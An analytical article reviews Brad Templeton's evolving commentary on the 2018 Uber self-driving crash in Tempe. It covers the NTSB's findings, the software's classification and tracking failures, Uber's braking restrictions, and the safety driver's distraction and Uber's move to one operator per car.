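# Brad Templeton's analysis of the 2018 Uber self-driving fatality in Tempe

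## The crash in Tempe and Templeton's writing on it

Shortly before ten on the night of Sunday 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was probably the first fatal collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian, according to Fortune (2018). Brad Templeton, a software developer and consultant who had advised Google's self-driving car project, published his first analysis the next day. He kept writing about the crash until after federal investigators issued their final report in November 2019, correcting himself as documents came out. His posts discuss sensors and code in some detail, but throughout them he makes a more general argument about how much an unfinished self-driving car may get wrong on a public road and whose job it is to catch the mistakes.

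### The crash

The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90, a sport utility vehicle that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had modified to drive itself along routes mapped beforehand. A 44-year-old woman sat at the wheel as the safety driver (the NTSB's term is "vehicle operator"), the person who monitors a self-driving test car and must take over when it errs. Developers call it an intervention when a safety driver takes control from the software.

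The SUV was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. It was traveling in the right-hand lane of northbound North Mill Avenue at 45 mph, the speed limit. The road was dry and the street lights were on. A landscaped median about 71 feet wide lay to the left, beyond the other northbound lanes. Its X-shaped brick paving made it look like a place to walk, but signs prohibited pedestrians from crossing. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north. Herzberg started across the northbound lanes with the bicycle at her left side.

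| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The safety driver looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 seconds | Uber's software first detects Herzberg |
| 1.2 seconds | The software determines that a collision is imminent, and its design leaves the response to the safety driver |
| About 1 second | The safety driver looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | The safety driver begins to steer left |
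| Impact | The SUV hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

In the seconds between detection and impact, the software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it never correctly predicted her path. The car slowed from 45 to 39 mph because the software had planned a right turn at the next intersection, not in response to her. Herzberg died at the scene. Tests of her blood found drugs that can impair perception and judgement. The safety driver was unhurt.

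### What the NTSB found

The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends changes. It does not assign fault or legal liability, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages over the accident. Its main finding is the "probable cause", a formal statement of what led to the accident, and it identifies contributing factors separately.

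That finding came only in the final report, which the board adopted on 19 November 2019. The preliminary report of May 2018 set out facts gathered in the first weeks and named no cause, and some of its contents were later revised. Templeton took from it that the safety driver had been looking at Uber's diagnostic screen, but according to the final report, she was streaming a television show on her phone. On 5 November 2019 the agency released more than 400 pages of supporting documents, again without assigning a cause, as Fortune (2019) noted.

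According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the vehicle operator did not keep watch on the road or on how the software was driving, because her own phone distracted her throughout the trip. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk, ineffective oversight of vehicle operators, and a lack of adequate mechanisms for dealing with automation complacency, the decline in a person's attention while supervising a machine that usually works. The board attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

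That statement does not mention Uber's software or the federal road-safety regulator. The board did find that the software had known limitations and that Uber had not managed the risk they posed, and it sent the regulator recommendations. Templeton's summary on the day of the hearing was slightly imprecise because he listed weak federal regulation, along with Arizona's, among the things the board had blamed.

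### Who Templeton is

Templeton founded two software companies and chaired the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, from 2000 to 2010. According to his biography at the University of British Columbia, he advised Google's self-driving car team for two years. On his website, *Brad Templeton Home*, he says he was a member of that project's early team and advised the chief executives of Cruise and Zoox, two other self-driving car companies, on their founding. He wrote about the crash mainly on his blog, where he calls self-driving cars "robocars". By the time of the final report, he was publishing his pieces at Forbes and reposting or summarising them on the blog.

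These ties have some bearing on how far to trust Templeton, because they gave him possible reasons to be hard on Uber and easy on road testing in general. Google's project became Waymo, a direct rival that had sued Uber over lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and works as well in darkness as in daylight. Templeton regularly holds Waymo up as the better team. The Foresight Institute's *Brad Templeton* lists him as an adviser to Quanergy, a lidar company, and Starship, which makes delivery robots.

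This matters little for his claims about the sensors, because the investigators' data later supported them. Radar and lidar had detected Herzberg more than 100 metres away. It matters more for his argument that every team's early cars fail badly, because part of his evidence is his own experience ("I've been in cars that suddenly tried to drive off the road"), which outsiders have few ways to check.

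### The pieces in order

- 19 March 2018: *Uber robocar hits and kills pedestrian in Arizona* (2018). The police account, with a first doubt about the sensors.
- 20 March 2018: *New facts and questions on Uber robocar fatality* (2018). The lanes Herzberg had already crossed, and a corrected speed limit.
- 21 March 2018: *It certainly looks bad for Uber* (2018). His reading of the police video.
- 25 March 2018: *Almost every thing that went wrong in the Uber fatality* (2018). The general argument that nearly every failure was terrible and also one to plan for.
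- 30 March 2018: *How does a robocar see a pedestrian* (2018). The stages between sensor and brake, with four guesses at the fault.
- Early May 2018: *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system* (2018). A leak about software tuned to ignore harmless objects.
- 24 May 2018: *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality* (2018). The preliminary report.
- After the preliminary report: *Did Uber really botch the switch to one driver*. A timeline of the failure, and Uber's move from two people in the car to one.
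- 29 June 2018: Robohub's *Don't watch TV while safety driving* (2018). The police evidence about the safety driver's phone.
- Early November 2019: a long Forbes article on the NTSB's findings, written before the hearing.
- 19 November 2019: *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality* (2019). The probable cause, and a correction to the Forbes article.
- After the final report: *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*. A review of the leaks, which he thought had scored badly.

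Another post, *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, connects Uber's restrictions on emergency braking to a demonstration planned for its chief executive.

Templeton's Forbes article of early November concentrated on two newly disclosed software faults. One was a flaw in object tracking, which is how software matches an object it detects now to one it detected a moment ago. The other was a supposed inability to identify pedestrians outside crosswalks, but he and much of the press had misread the documents on this point. He withdrew the claim in *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality*. He also complained that readers had taken the technical faults for the cause of the crash, although he had written that they were not.

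### From the police account to the video

Little was certain on the first day. Tempe's police chief told a newspaper that the collision would have been difficult to avoid "in any kind of mode", human or autonomous, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows into the road (Fortune, 2018). Templeton gave much the same account in *Uber robocar hits and kills pedestrian in Arizona*, writing that she was in the dark and the safety driver could not see her until the car hit her. He warned that any of this might turn out to be wrong, and some of it did, including the 35 mph speed limit he took from the police and his statement that Herzberg died in hospital. He also suggested that Uber might escape liability because the car had the right of way and a homeless victim might leave no relatives to sue, speculation that one reader called "pretty disgusting".

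The car's failure to react bothered Templeton from the start, because darkness might excuse a human driver but lidar works in the dark. By the next day he was more puzzled. The police said the pedestrian had come from the left, yet the debris lay in the right-hand lane, so she must have crossed two turning lanes, a through lane and half of another before the SUV reached her. In *New facts and questions on Uber robocar fatality*, he noted that the lidar could see about 100 metres and the car was travelling at 20 metres a second. A walking pedestrian would therefore have been in view for almost five seconds. He found this so odd that he asked the police to confirm her direction. In the comments, he wondered whether they had mixed up east and west, and readers pointed out the 45 mph sign. His estimate was close to the 5.6 seconds in the final report.

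Video from the car, which the police released on 21 March, established that Herzberg had crossed from left to right. She becomes visible in the dashcam footage only about a second and a half before the impact. In *It certainly looks bad for Uber*, Templeton granted that nobody could have braked in time with that little warning, but he did not accept that the footage showed what a person could have seen. The human eye handles bright and dark areas in one scene far better than that camera did, and he thought an attentive driver should have been able to see her more than five seconds ahead. A second clip showed the safety driver looking down. The NTSB later reached a similar but more guarded conclusion, that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact.

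Two days after suggesting that Uber might owe nothing, Templeton urged it to offer the family a generous settlement at once. He now wrote that any self-driving car built to "good practices" should have avoided this collision whatever the pedestrian did.

But Templeton also wrote in the same post that prototypes will fail, which is why they carry safety drivers. He explained in the comments that after a safety driver intervenes, developers typically replay the recorded data in a simulator to learn what the car would have done otherwise. If the simulation ends in "contact", the team treats the event as very serious, even though nobody was hurt. He had first written that most test cars still suffered software "crashes which shut them down entirely". After a reader who compared this with aviation was appalled, Templeton conceded that he had overstated the problem, and the post now says "faults"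 instead. He revised several of the early posts in place, so the versions online mix first impressions with later knowledge.

### What mainly failed

People who have studied the same evidence still disagree about where the main failure lay. Some put it in the software. Marquette University Law School's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunctions May Not Be So Complicated After All* (2020) stresses the programming errors, including the loss of an object's tracking history whenever the software reclassified it. In its probable cause finding, the NTSB attributed the crash to the person supervising the car.

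Marc Green, who writes on human factors in accidents, finds it inexplicable that the board named the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, as the cause and Uber and the state of Arizona only as contributors, when the board had itself described how vigilance fades over dozens of routine laps. He mainly blames the company and the regulators, who set the conditions she worked in. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* found a lack of vigilance in Uber, the state and the operator alike.

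Templeton agrees with the NTSB about the cause of the crash. He expects a prototype's software to fail, and he thinks the serious failure was in the human supervision meant to catch its mistakes. He blames both the safety driver and Uber's arrangements for supervising the car.

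## Why the car did not stop

Templeton thought software faults were normal in a prototype, but he still wanted to know what this one was. Twelve days after the crash, in *How does a robocar see a pedestrian*, he set out the steps between sensing a pedestrian and braking for her, and considered how each might have failed. He had no inside knowledge of Uber's design, so he described what most teams do:

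1. **Sense.** Lidar, radar and cameras report what is around the car. Radar is weaker on things that move across the car's path.
2. **Classify.** The software combines the readings and works out what kind of thing each object is (its classification).
3. **Track.** It links each object to its position in earlier scans, which gives a speed and a direction. Lidar typically scans ten times a second.
4. **Predict.** It projects the object's path. The classification matters here because a pedestrian can suddenly go sideways and a car can't.
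5. **Plan.** If the object's path crosses the car's, the software makes a new plan, usually to brake.
6. **Brake.** A smaller computer sends the commands to the brakes, throttle and steering.

Real systems mix these steps together. An object's movement helps to identify it, for example, as well as the other way round.

Templeton thought most of the steps were unlikely to have failed. A dead sensor should have set off an alarm, and the brakes must have worked a minute or so earlier in the town centre. He didn't expect the software to lose track of a slow pedestrian with nothing else near her, or to mispredict a path as simple as hers. It turned out that the software did fail at both tracking and prediction.

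### The four guesses

"Nothing looks really probable," Templeton wrote, before offering four possibilities:

- Uber was testing the car on cameras alone, and the computer vision failed.
- The software had an ordinary bug, triggered by something unusual enough that earlier testing had missed it.
- Commands were not reaching the brakes and throttle, and nothing had detected the failure.
- The software had classified Herzberg as a cyclist riding north, along the road instead of across it.

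A reader called Anthony repeatedly questioned the possibility that the car might have mistaken the victim for a cyclist heading away from it. He argued that lidar would surely show within a second that she was not moving forward. Templeton agreed that the mistake would be "very odd", but he had listed it because a cyclist heading away was the only vulnerable road user he could imagine a car not slowing for.

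The day after the NTSB's preliminary report came out in May, Templeton claimed in *Did Uber really botch the switch to one driver* that two of the four had proved right. One was the misclassification as a bicycle, and the other was "the car wanting to stop but being unable to actuate the brakes". The NTSB's final report allows a stricter test because it shows how the software's classifications and predictions changed in the last seconds.

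| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other, meaning unknown (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
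| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

Templeton guessed that the software had mistaken Herzberg for a cyclist travelling up the next lane, and he was fairly accurate. The software did treat her that way for about a second, starting 2.5 seconds before impact. But it had already made much the same mistake while classifying her as a vehicle, so the bicycle classification was only part of the problem.

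Templeton's guess about the brakes was wrong. The software reported no system failures on the trip, and it did not brake hard because Uber had programmed it not to. Templeton admitted that he had never suspected Uber of deliberately blocking hard braking, and he could count the guess as correct only by describing it more loosely than he had in March. His suggestion of an ordinary bug, which he did not claim as a success, was arguably closer. A person walking a bicycle exposed a flaw that Uber's testing had missed, although the flaw was in the design rather than the code.

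Templeton's best guess was separate from the four. In the post where he claimed his two successes, he suggested that the software might not have connected "the unknown, car and bicycle as the same object". Documents released a year and a half later showed that this was very nearly what happened.

### Discarding her history

According to the NTSB, Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and its "goal", the usual behaviour of that kind of object in that place. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, had the goal of continuing along the lane. Unknown objects had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using that object's earlier positions.

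Suppose a person is crossing from the left at 1.5 metres a second and the software records her position once a second. She is 6 metres from the car's lane, then 4.5, then 3. The software can use any two of these positions to calculate her speed and predict that she will reach the lane in two more seconds. But if her classification changes from "vehicle" to "other" at the third reading, the software drops the first two positions. It can't calculate her speed from the one that remains, so it predicts that she will stay where she is. If the classification then changes back to "vehicle", the software starts again from one position, and once the classification settles, it ignores her sideways movement and predicts that she will continue along her own lane. The real software took readings much more often, but it also changed its classification of Herzberg several times in little more than a second.

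In *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality*, Templeton called this "the real technical error". He argued that self-driving cars misclassify things all the time, and that tracking is supposed to make up for those mistakes. The software did not need to classify Herzberg correctly to detect that she was crossing the road.

That is persuasive but may not be the whole explanation. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact the classification stayed at "bicycle", so the software had up to a second of history to use. Herzberg would have walked about a metre and a half towards the SUV's lane in that time, but the software still predicted that she would continue up the lane to the left of it. It apparently gave more weight to the usual behaviour of bicycles than to her recent movement.

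Templeton was also puzzled that investigators reported so little about the cameras. He thought cameras should have had a better chance than lidar of recognising Herzberg, because at a distance lidar returns only a diffuse blob of dots from someone walking a bicycle. The NTSB gives a partial answer, saying that she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact in the recording from the forward camera that Uber's software used.

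### The crosswalk correction

In early November 2019, most of the attention went to a different fault. Fortune reported that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. IEEE Spectrum wrongly reported that the software could not classify anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk, and Templeton made the same mistake.

When Templeton withdrew the claim, he explained that the software could recognise pedestrians anywhere but could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. This flaw affected only objects that the software had classified as pedestrians. It never classified Herzberg as one, so Templeton concluded that the flaw "played no role in this crash".

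The NTSB's final report, however, lists the missing goal among the reasons the software failed to predict her path, and one passage implies that the software failed to classify her as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk. But the report's description of the design supports Templeton's view. The software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks, and it could predict from their observed speed that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It is hard to see how a goal missing from the pedestrian category could have affected an object that the software had placed in a different category.

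### Two braking systems

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had finally determined that Herzberg was in the SUV's path. The car had two systems that could brake in an emergency, Volvo's and Uber's, and Uber had restricted both. Accounts of the crash sometimes confuse the two. *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop*, from the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, says the Volvo system recognised the emergency, but that system was off.

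The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, which warns the driver of a collision and then brakes if the driver does nothing. This system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that this was because their radars operated on the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module could not choose between commands from two systems. Templeton regarded switching it off as normal for a prototype. "You are building something better, and you can't have them competing," he wrote in *Don't watch TV while safety driving*.

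Uber's own software could brake, but only within limits. Its designers defined an emergency as any situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or braking that increased faster than 5 m/s² each second. In an emergency, the software held back for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the safety driver could take over. If braking within those limits could then prevent a collision, the software braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. It never braked hard just to make a collision less severe.

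The crash that killed Herzberg was one of those cases. The alert sounded only when action suppression ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. The safety driver took the wheel so soon afterwards that investigators couldn't tell whether the gentle slowdown had begun.

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because of false positives, where the software flags a hazard but there is nothing the car needs to avoid. Templeton had already worked this out from the preliminary report. In *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, he explained that a car that often braked hard for these "ghosts" would be impossible to ride in, and dangerous for anyone without a seat belt and for the driver behind. If the software couldn't tell ghosts from people, leaving emergency braking to the safety driver was a defensible choice.

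Templeton found it very odd that the car gave no signal when the software recognised the emergency. A sound, a flash of lights or a light jab of the brakes would have got the safety driver's attention. Moderate braking would also have reduced the force of a real collision and done little harm if the hazard proved false. He thought the software should have left doubtful cases to the human but braked hard by itself when its confidence was high enough that false positives almost never occurred.

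Templeton recognised that a confidence threshold might have failed in this case. The software had not connected the bicycle ahead with the "car" it had been following in the next lane, so the bicycle seemed to come from nowhere, which he noted is typical of a false positive.

An independent backup would not have had that weakness. A week after the crash, in *Almost every thing that went wrong in the Uber fatality*, Templeton called for a "reptile brain", a simple low-level system that could read the raw sensor data and sound an alarm or brake if the main software failed. He also suggested leaving Volvo's system on only to warn the safety driver. That would have kept it from competing with Uber's system for control of the brakes, but the two systems' radars could still have interfered with each other.

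Anthony was not persuaded by the point about ghosts. He imagined an Uber executive responding to the problem with "Let's disable the brakes, then." Templeton answered that "disabling" was misleading. The brakes worked, but Uber had judged its software unfit to make emergency decisions and left those to the safety driver, as every team does with whatever its car can't yet handle. He said the word fit Volvo's system better. Templeton was right about the brakes, but Anthony had also asked why the car could not at least have braked gently, and Templeton agreed that the design was flawed in that respect.

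### What braking could have achieved

Templeton considered whether braking at the moment of recognition, which the preliminary report put at 1.3 seconds before impact, would have saved Herzberg. At 38 mph, a car covers 22 metres in that time. He gave the same distance for stopping under hard braking, which implies a deceleration of about 6.5 m/s². He concluded that the car "would have just barely touched her, or stopped with inches to spare".

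But 38 mph was roughly the speed at impact. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at about 43 mph (19.2 metres a second) and was about 25 metres from the pedestrian. The square of the impact speed is the square of the starting speed minus twice the deceleration times the distance. At Templeton's braking rate of 6.5 metres per second squared, that is 19.2² − (2 × 6.5 × 25), or about 44, so the car would have hit her at about 6.6 metres a second, or 15 mph.

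Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, gave a higher figure. The university's Radionavigation Laboratory quotes him as calculating that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph in the 1.3 seconds. His braking rate is almost the same as Templeton's, but the figures differ because a braking car takes longer to arrive. After 1.3 seconds it would still have been more than 5 metres short of Herzberg and slowing down.

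All of this assumes that full braking begins instantly. The table shows how a delay affects a car that starts at 43 mph and 25 metres away. The last column uses a deceleration of about 9 m/s², which Tempe police found the SUV could achieve on that road.

| Delay before full braking | Speed at impact, braking at 6.5 m/s² | Speed at impact, braking at 9 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 mph | Stops about 4 metres short |
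| 0.3 seconds | 24 mph | 11 mph |
| 0.5 seconds | 29 mph | 21 mph |

Templeton allowed at least half a second for a person to react to an alert, so the bottom row is roughly the case he meant when he wrote that an alerted driver would have hit her much more slowly. The final report's figures are slightly worse, putting recognition at 1.2 seconds before impact, when only about 22 metres remained. His conclusion still roughly holds for a car that braked at once and as hard as the road allowed.

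Uber's software could not have done that even without action suppression. It limited how quickly braking could increase, so it needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to its maximum of 7 m/s², but it had only 1.2 seconds.

These calculations also leave out Herzberg's own movement. Braking immediately at Templeton's rate would have delayed the car by about 0.6 seconds. At the walking pace he quoted of 7 feet in 1.3 seconds, she would have gone about 3 feet farther, perhaps enough to get clear.

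Volvo simulated for the NTSB what its own braking system would have done had it been on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of the 20 variations, the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to pass. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The system's pedestrian braking was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph, about the speed of the car. But Thatcham Research in Britain got a similar result on a test track, where a standard Volvo XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

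### The leak to The Information

In early May 2018, before any of these details were public, the news site The Information reported an explanation from inside Uber. According to that explanation, the sensors had detected Herzberg, but Uber had tuned the software to react less to harmless objects such as plastic bags and had taken the tuning too far. Fortune (2018) described the software as overly inclined to dismiss objects in its path. Uber declined to comment on the specifics.

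Templeton found the leaked story believable but strange. In *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system*, he wrote that a car may ignore something it has positively identified as a bird or a bag, but must stop if the identification is uncertain. Herzberg was much larger than a bag and moved more steadily. He wondered whether the software had detected the bags on her bicycle and missed the bicycle itself, but he doubted it. He became more sceptical of the story when the preliminary report did not mention such a filter, and after the final report he counted it among the leaks that had misled people.

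Commenters on *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth* argued at length about whether the leak had accurately described action suppression. Some said it had, since Uber had added a delay to cope with false positives and the delay was too long. Others said that a filter for harmless objects identifies particular objects to ignore, whereas action suppression delayed the response to every emergency, real or false.

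The leak was accurate about Uber's motive and the slow reaction but misleading about the main failure. The software treated Herzberg as something stationary or travelling in another lane, rather than dismissing her as a plastic bag, and it had been doing so for about four seconds before action suppression began.

### What Uber changed

Uber had changed most of this by the time it returned to public roads in December 2018. According to the NTSB, the software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber phased out action suppression, let the software brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe, and allowed braking to build up four times as fast.

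Uber then simulated the crash with a September 2018 version of the software. In the simulation, it classified Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, early enough to avoid her. Uber ran this test itself on a crash it had already studied closely, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar situation. The company also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

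Volvo's automatic emergency braking now stayed on while Uber's software was driving. To allow this, Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority over the brakes.

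## The safety driver and Uber's responsibility

Uber relied on the safety driver to catch whatever its software missed, but she was not looking at the road for most of the last six seconds before the crash. Templeton twice changed his account of what she was looking at as new evidence came out.

The March 2018 police video shows the safety driver's face but not what she was looking at. In *It certainly looks bad for Uber*, Templeton wrote that she seemed to be looking at a phone. Two months later, the NTSB's preliminary report listed monitoring diagnostic messages on a dashboard screen among her duties. Templeton then stated in *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality* that she "was not looking at her phone" but at that screen. He thought a person alone in the car should not have been given this job, so he shifted much of the blame from her to Uber.

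The story about the screen came from the safety driver, who told NTSB investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet and that her personal phone had been in her purse. The tablet's records show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Hulu's records show that her account was streaming a television program from 9:16 to 9:59 pm, and the crash happened at 9:58. Police released this evidence in June 2018, and Templeton changed his explanation again that month. The NTSB's final report supported his revised explanation in November 2019.

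Investigators also used footage from a camera facing her to work out where she had been looking. While the SUV was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in roughly the last three minutes, and the final glance lasted about five seconds, ending one second before impact. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the previous lap, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She knew the route well. The NTSB says she had completed it 73 times with the software driving, while Green, in *Death By Uber 1*, counts 72 completed laps and puts the crash on the 73rd.

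Lawyers for the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, later offered another explanation, according to Nieman Storyboard's *Reconstructing a murky maze of blame*, an annotated reprint of Lauren Smiley's 2022 Wired article about Vasquez. They said in a court filing that she was only listening to the show, on a phone on the passenger seat. They argued that the phone by her knee was her work phone, and that she was reading company Slack messages on it. They pointed out that the video shows her reaching towards the passenger side after the crash for her personal phone to call 911.

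Green repeats as fact the explanation that Vasquez was reading Slack, and says the test protocol required it. But several former employees told Smiley that solo operators were supposed to check Slack only on breaks or when they had pulled over. The Slack explanation also differs from what Vasquez told the NTSB, which concluded that the phone in the console was her personal one. If she was reading Slack, Templeton's May 2018 theory was closer to the truth than he later believed, because watching those messages had once been a second operator's job.

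### From two operators to one

When Vasquez began training in 2017, two people rode in each of Uber's test cars. One sat at the wheel and watched the road. The other used a laptop to follow the car's planned path and note anything unusual.

Templeton explained in *Did Uber really botch the switch to one driver* how a second operator makes testing safer. The screen shows how the software is classifying objects, so the operator watching it can warn the driver when the classification of a pedestrian keeps changing. He thought this might be why the car had no audible alert when it recognised an emergency. Uber may have been relying on the second operator to shout, and then removed that operator without adding an alert to the car.

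Templeton guessed that Uber had merged the two jobs in a rush and "without thinking", to build up miles before a demonstration for its new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. According to press reports, Khosrowshahi had considered cancelling the project.

The evidence that Uber was rushing is stronger than the evidence that the demonstration caused the rush. Uber switched to having drivers work alone in September and October 2017, about five months before the crash. Former employees told Smiley that managers spent that year urging operators to "crush miles". Jonathan Barentine, who trained operators in Tempe, said that test programmes normally let a driver work alone only when the software is more mature, and that the change made his colleagues "very uneasy".

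Uber denied that cost was a factor. It told the NTSB that using one operator per car let it run more cars, and that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person. But Uber had not replaced the second operator's other role, which was to help watch the road.

The NTSB found that cutting the crew from two operators to one had removed a safeguard and given the remaining operator more to do, including a task that sometimes meant looking away from the road. Anthony, the persistent commenter on Templeton's blog, said that Uber had moved to "less than one safety driver". In this crash the lost safeguard probably mattered more than the extra work, since Vasquez was not using the tablet. A second operator might have spotted Herzberg, or objected much earlier to Vasquez's phone use. Two operators whom Uber fired for taking photographs at the wheel told Smiley they would never have done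 it with a colleague in the car.

Templeton learned in 2019 that Uber had 254 operators for 40 cars in Tempe. In *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality*, he called the move to one operator per car "baffling", because the company seemed to have plenty of people to put two in each. It had enough for a single shift, but not for running every car around the clock. Forty cars on three eight-hour shifts a day need crews for 840 shifts a week. If each operator works five shifts, that takes 336 people with two in a car and 168 with one. Templeton had guessed in May 2018 that Uber wanted to test every car day and night, which would explain why 254 operators were not enough to put two in each car.

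### Who caused the crash

Templeton called the NTSB's decision not to name the technology as a cause "a correct cause ruling". He argued that every test car has faults that would lead to a crash under a negligent safety driver, so blaming the faults means blaming this whole way of testing. He doubted that any team had avoided an early period when its software was as unreliable as Uber's, but other teams' safety drivers had dealt with the mistakes.

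Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, similarly argues that lapses are normal in someone who watches a car drive itself around the same loop dozens of times, just as faults are normal in prototype software. Green asks who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the collision. Vasquez had a few seconds at best, while Uber had months and large resources but still removed the second person from the car. He also faults Uber for testing with an SUV, which is more likely than an ordinary car to kill a pedestrian it hits.

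Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers a warning about the car programme. According to Nieman Storyboard, he complained that some drivers seemed poorly trained and were damaging cars nearly every other day. He urged the company to put a second operator back in each car.

Green also tries to explain why the NTSB named Vasquez as the cause despite its own evidence that vigilance fades. He suspects investigators habitually pick the last person who could have prevented an accident, and cites a review of 27 NTSB investigations, 26 of which named a human cause. But Herzberg's actions and the software's errors came just as late, and the board treated Herzberg as a contributing factor and left the software out. Green also objects to the term "automation complacency" because it relabels inattention as a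 state of mind and makes a predictable effect of the job sound like a personal failing.

Templeton and the NTSB already accept much of this. The board called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and found that Uber had not done enough to counter it. Uber recorded its operators on video but rarely watched the recordings. Even with so few checks, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and fired nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos, and Uber had given her an award for her performance. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, described the crash as "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company.

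Within a week of the crash, Templeton wrote in *Almost every thing that went wrong in the Uber fatality* that safety drivers will sometimes look away. He added that they are probably more prone to this than people driving their own cars, and that the temptation grows as the software needs fewer interventions.

The remaining disagreement is largely about which failures to call causes. Templeton excuses the software because every prototype has faults, and he singles out departures from normal practice. By that test, Uber's supervision should count as much as the driver's conduct, since he also says almost all other companies used two people. The NTSB separates probable cause from contributing factors, which makes Uber's part look smaller than Templeton's reasoning implies.

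Green is less convincing when he calls Vasquez's behaviour inevitable. A company can predict that some operators will use their phones, but it doesn't follow that each of them must. Flavio Beltran, one of the two men fired over photographs, told Smiley that what Vasquez did went far beyond his own lapse. The research cited by the NTSB suggests that people miss failures most when failures are rare, but Uber's software was not especially reliable. Templeton cites a New York Times report that it needed an intervention every 13 miles on average, little more than one lap of the test loop.

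Green also makes the much stronger claim that looking away "had no effect on the outcome". He argues that few supervisors would have avoided a person in dark clothes who approached from the side in an unlikely place, because monitoring automation slows people's reactions even when they are watching the road. He cites research suggesting that some people need up to seven seconds to take over.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin responding. The SUV came out of a curve 243 feet before the point of impact, and the board calculated that braking within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped it in time. The 1.9-second figure appears cautious, because the board seems to have subtracted the car's stopping time rather than its stopping distance. At 44 mph, with the hard braking that police measured on that road, the SUV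 needed about 70 feet to stop. That left 173 feet, or about 2.7 seconds, to react. Templeton put many people's reaction times at 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, so most attentive drivers should have been able to stop in time.

It is not entirely clear how visible Herzberg was. In a police test at the scene, an officer driving the SUV could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, but he was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. Green may therefore be right that some alert drivers would have hit her. His claim that looking at the road would have made no difference is much less plausible. If it were true, better supervision might not have saved Herzberg either, and Green's criticism of Uber would have to rest more on the software.

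### Keeping a safety driver alert

Templeton suggested several remedies in the first week after the crash. Companies could test applicants' reactions and ability to stay attentive, give drivers more breaks, and lock up their phones. Cameras could track drivers' gaze and trigger a beep when they looked away from the road for too long. The Volvo had its own driver alertness monitor, but like the car's other safety systems, it was off while Uber's software was driving.

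Templeton's most unusual idea was for the car to make small mistakes on purpose. It would start to drift out of its lane when this was safe, and correct itself if the safety driver did nothing. A person who has to grab the wheel three times an hour, and is scored on it, is less likely to miss the one real emergency in a week. This fits the research on rare failures, and Uber's trainers already programmed cars to make mistakes on a closed track. But drivers might only get better at noticing drift, which would not necessarily help them notice a pedestrian.

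Templeton wanted two people in a car that needed frequent interventions. He conceded that the second person spends most of the time looking at a screen, and counted the pair as "1.3 sets of eyes".

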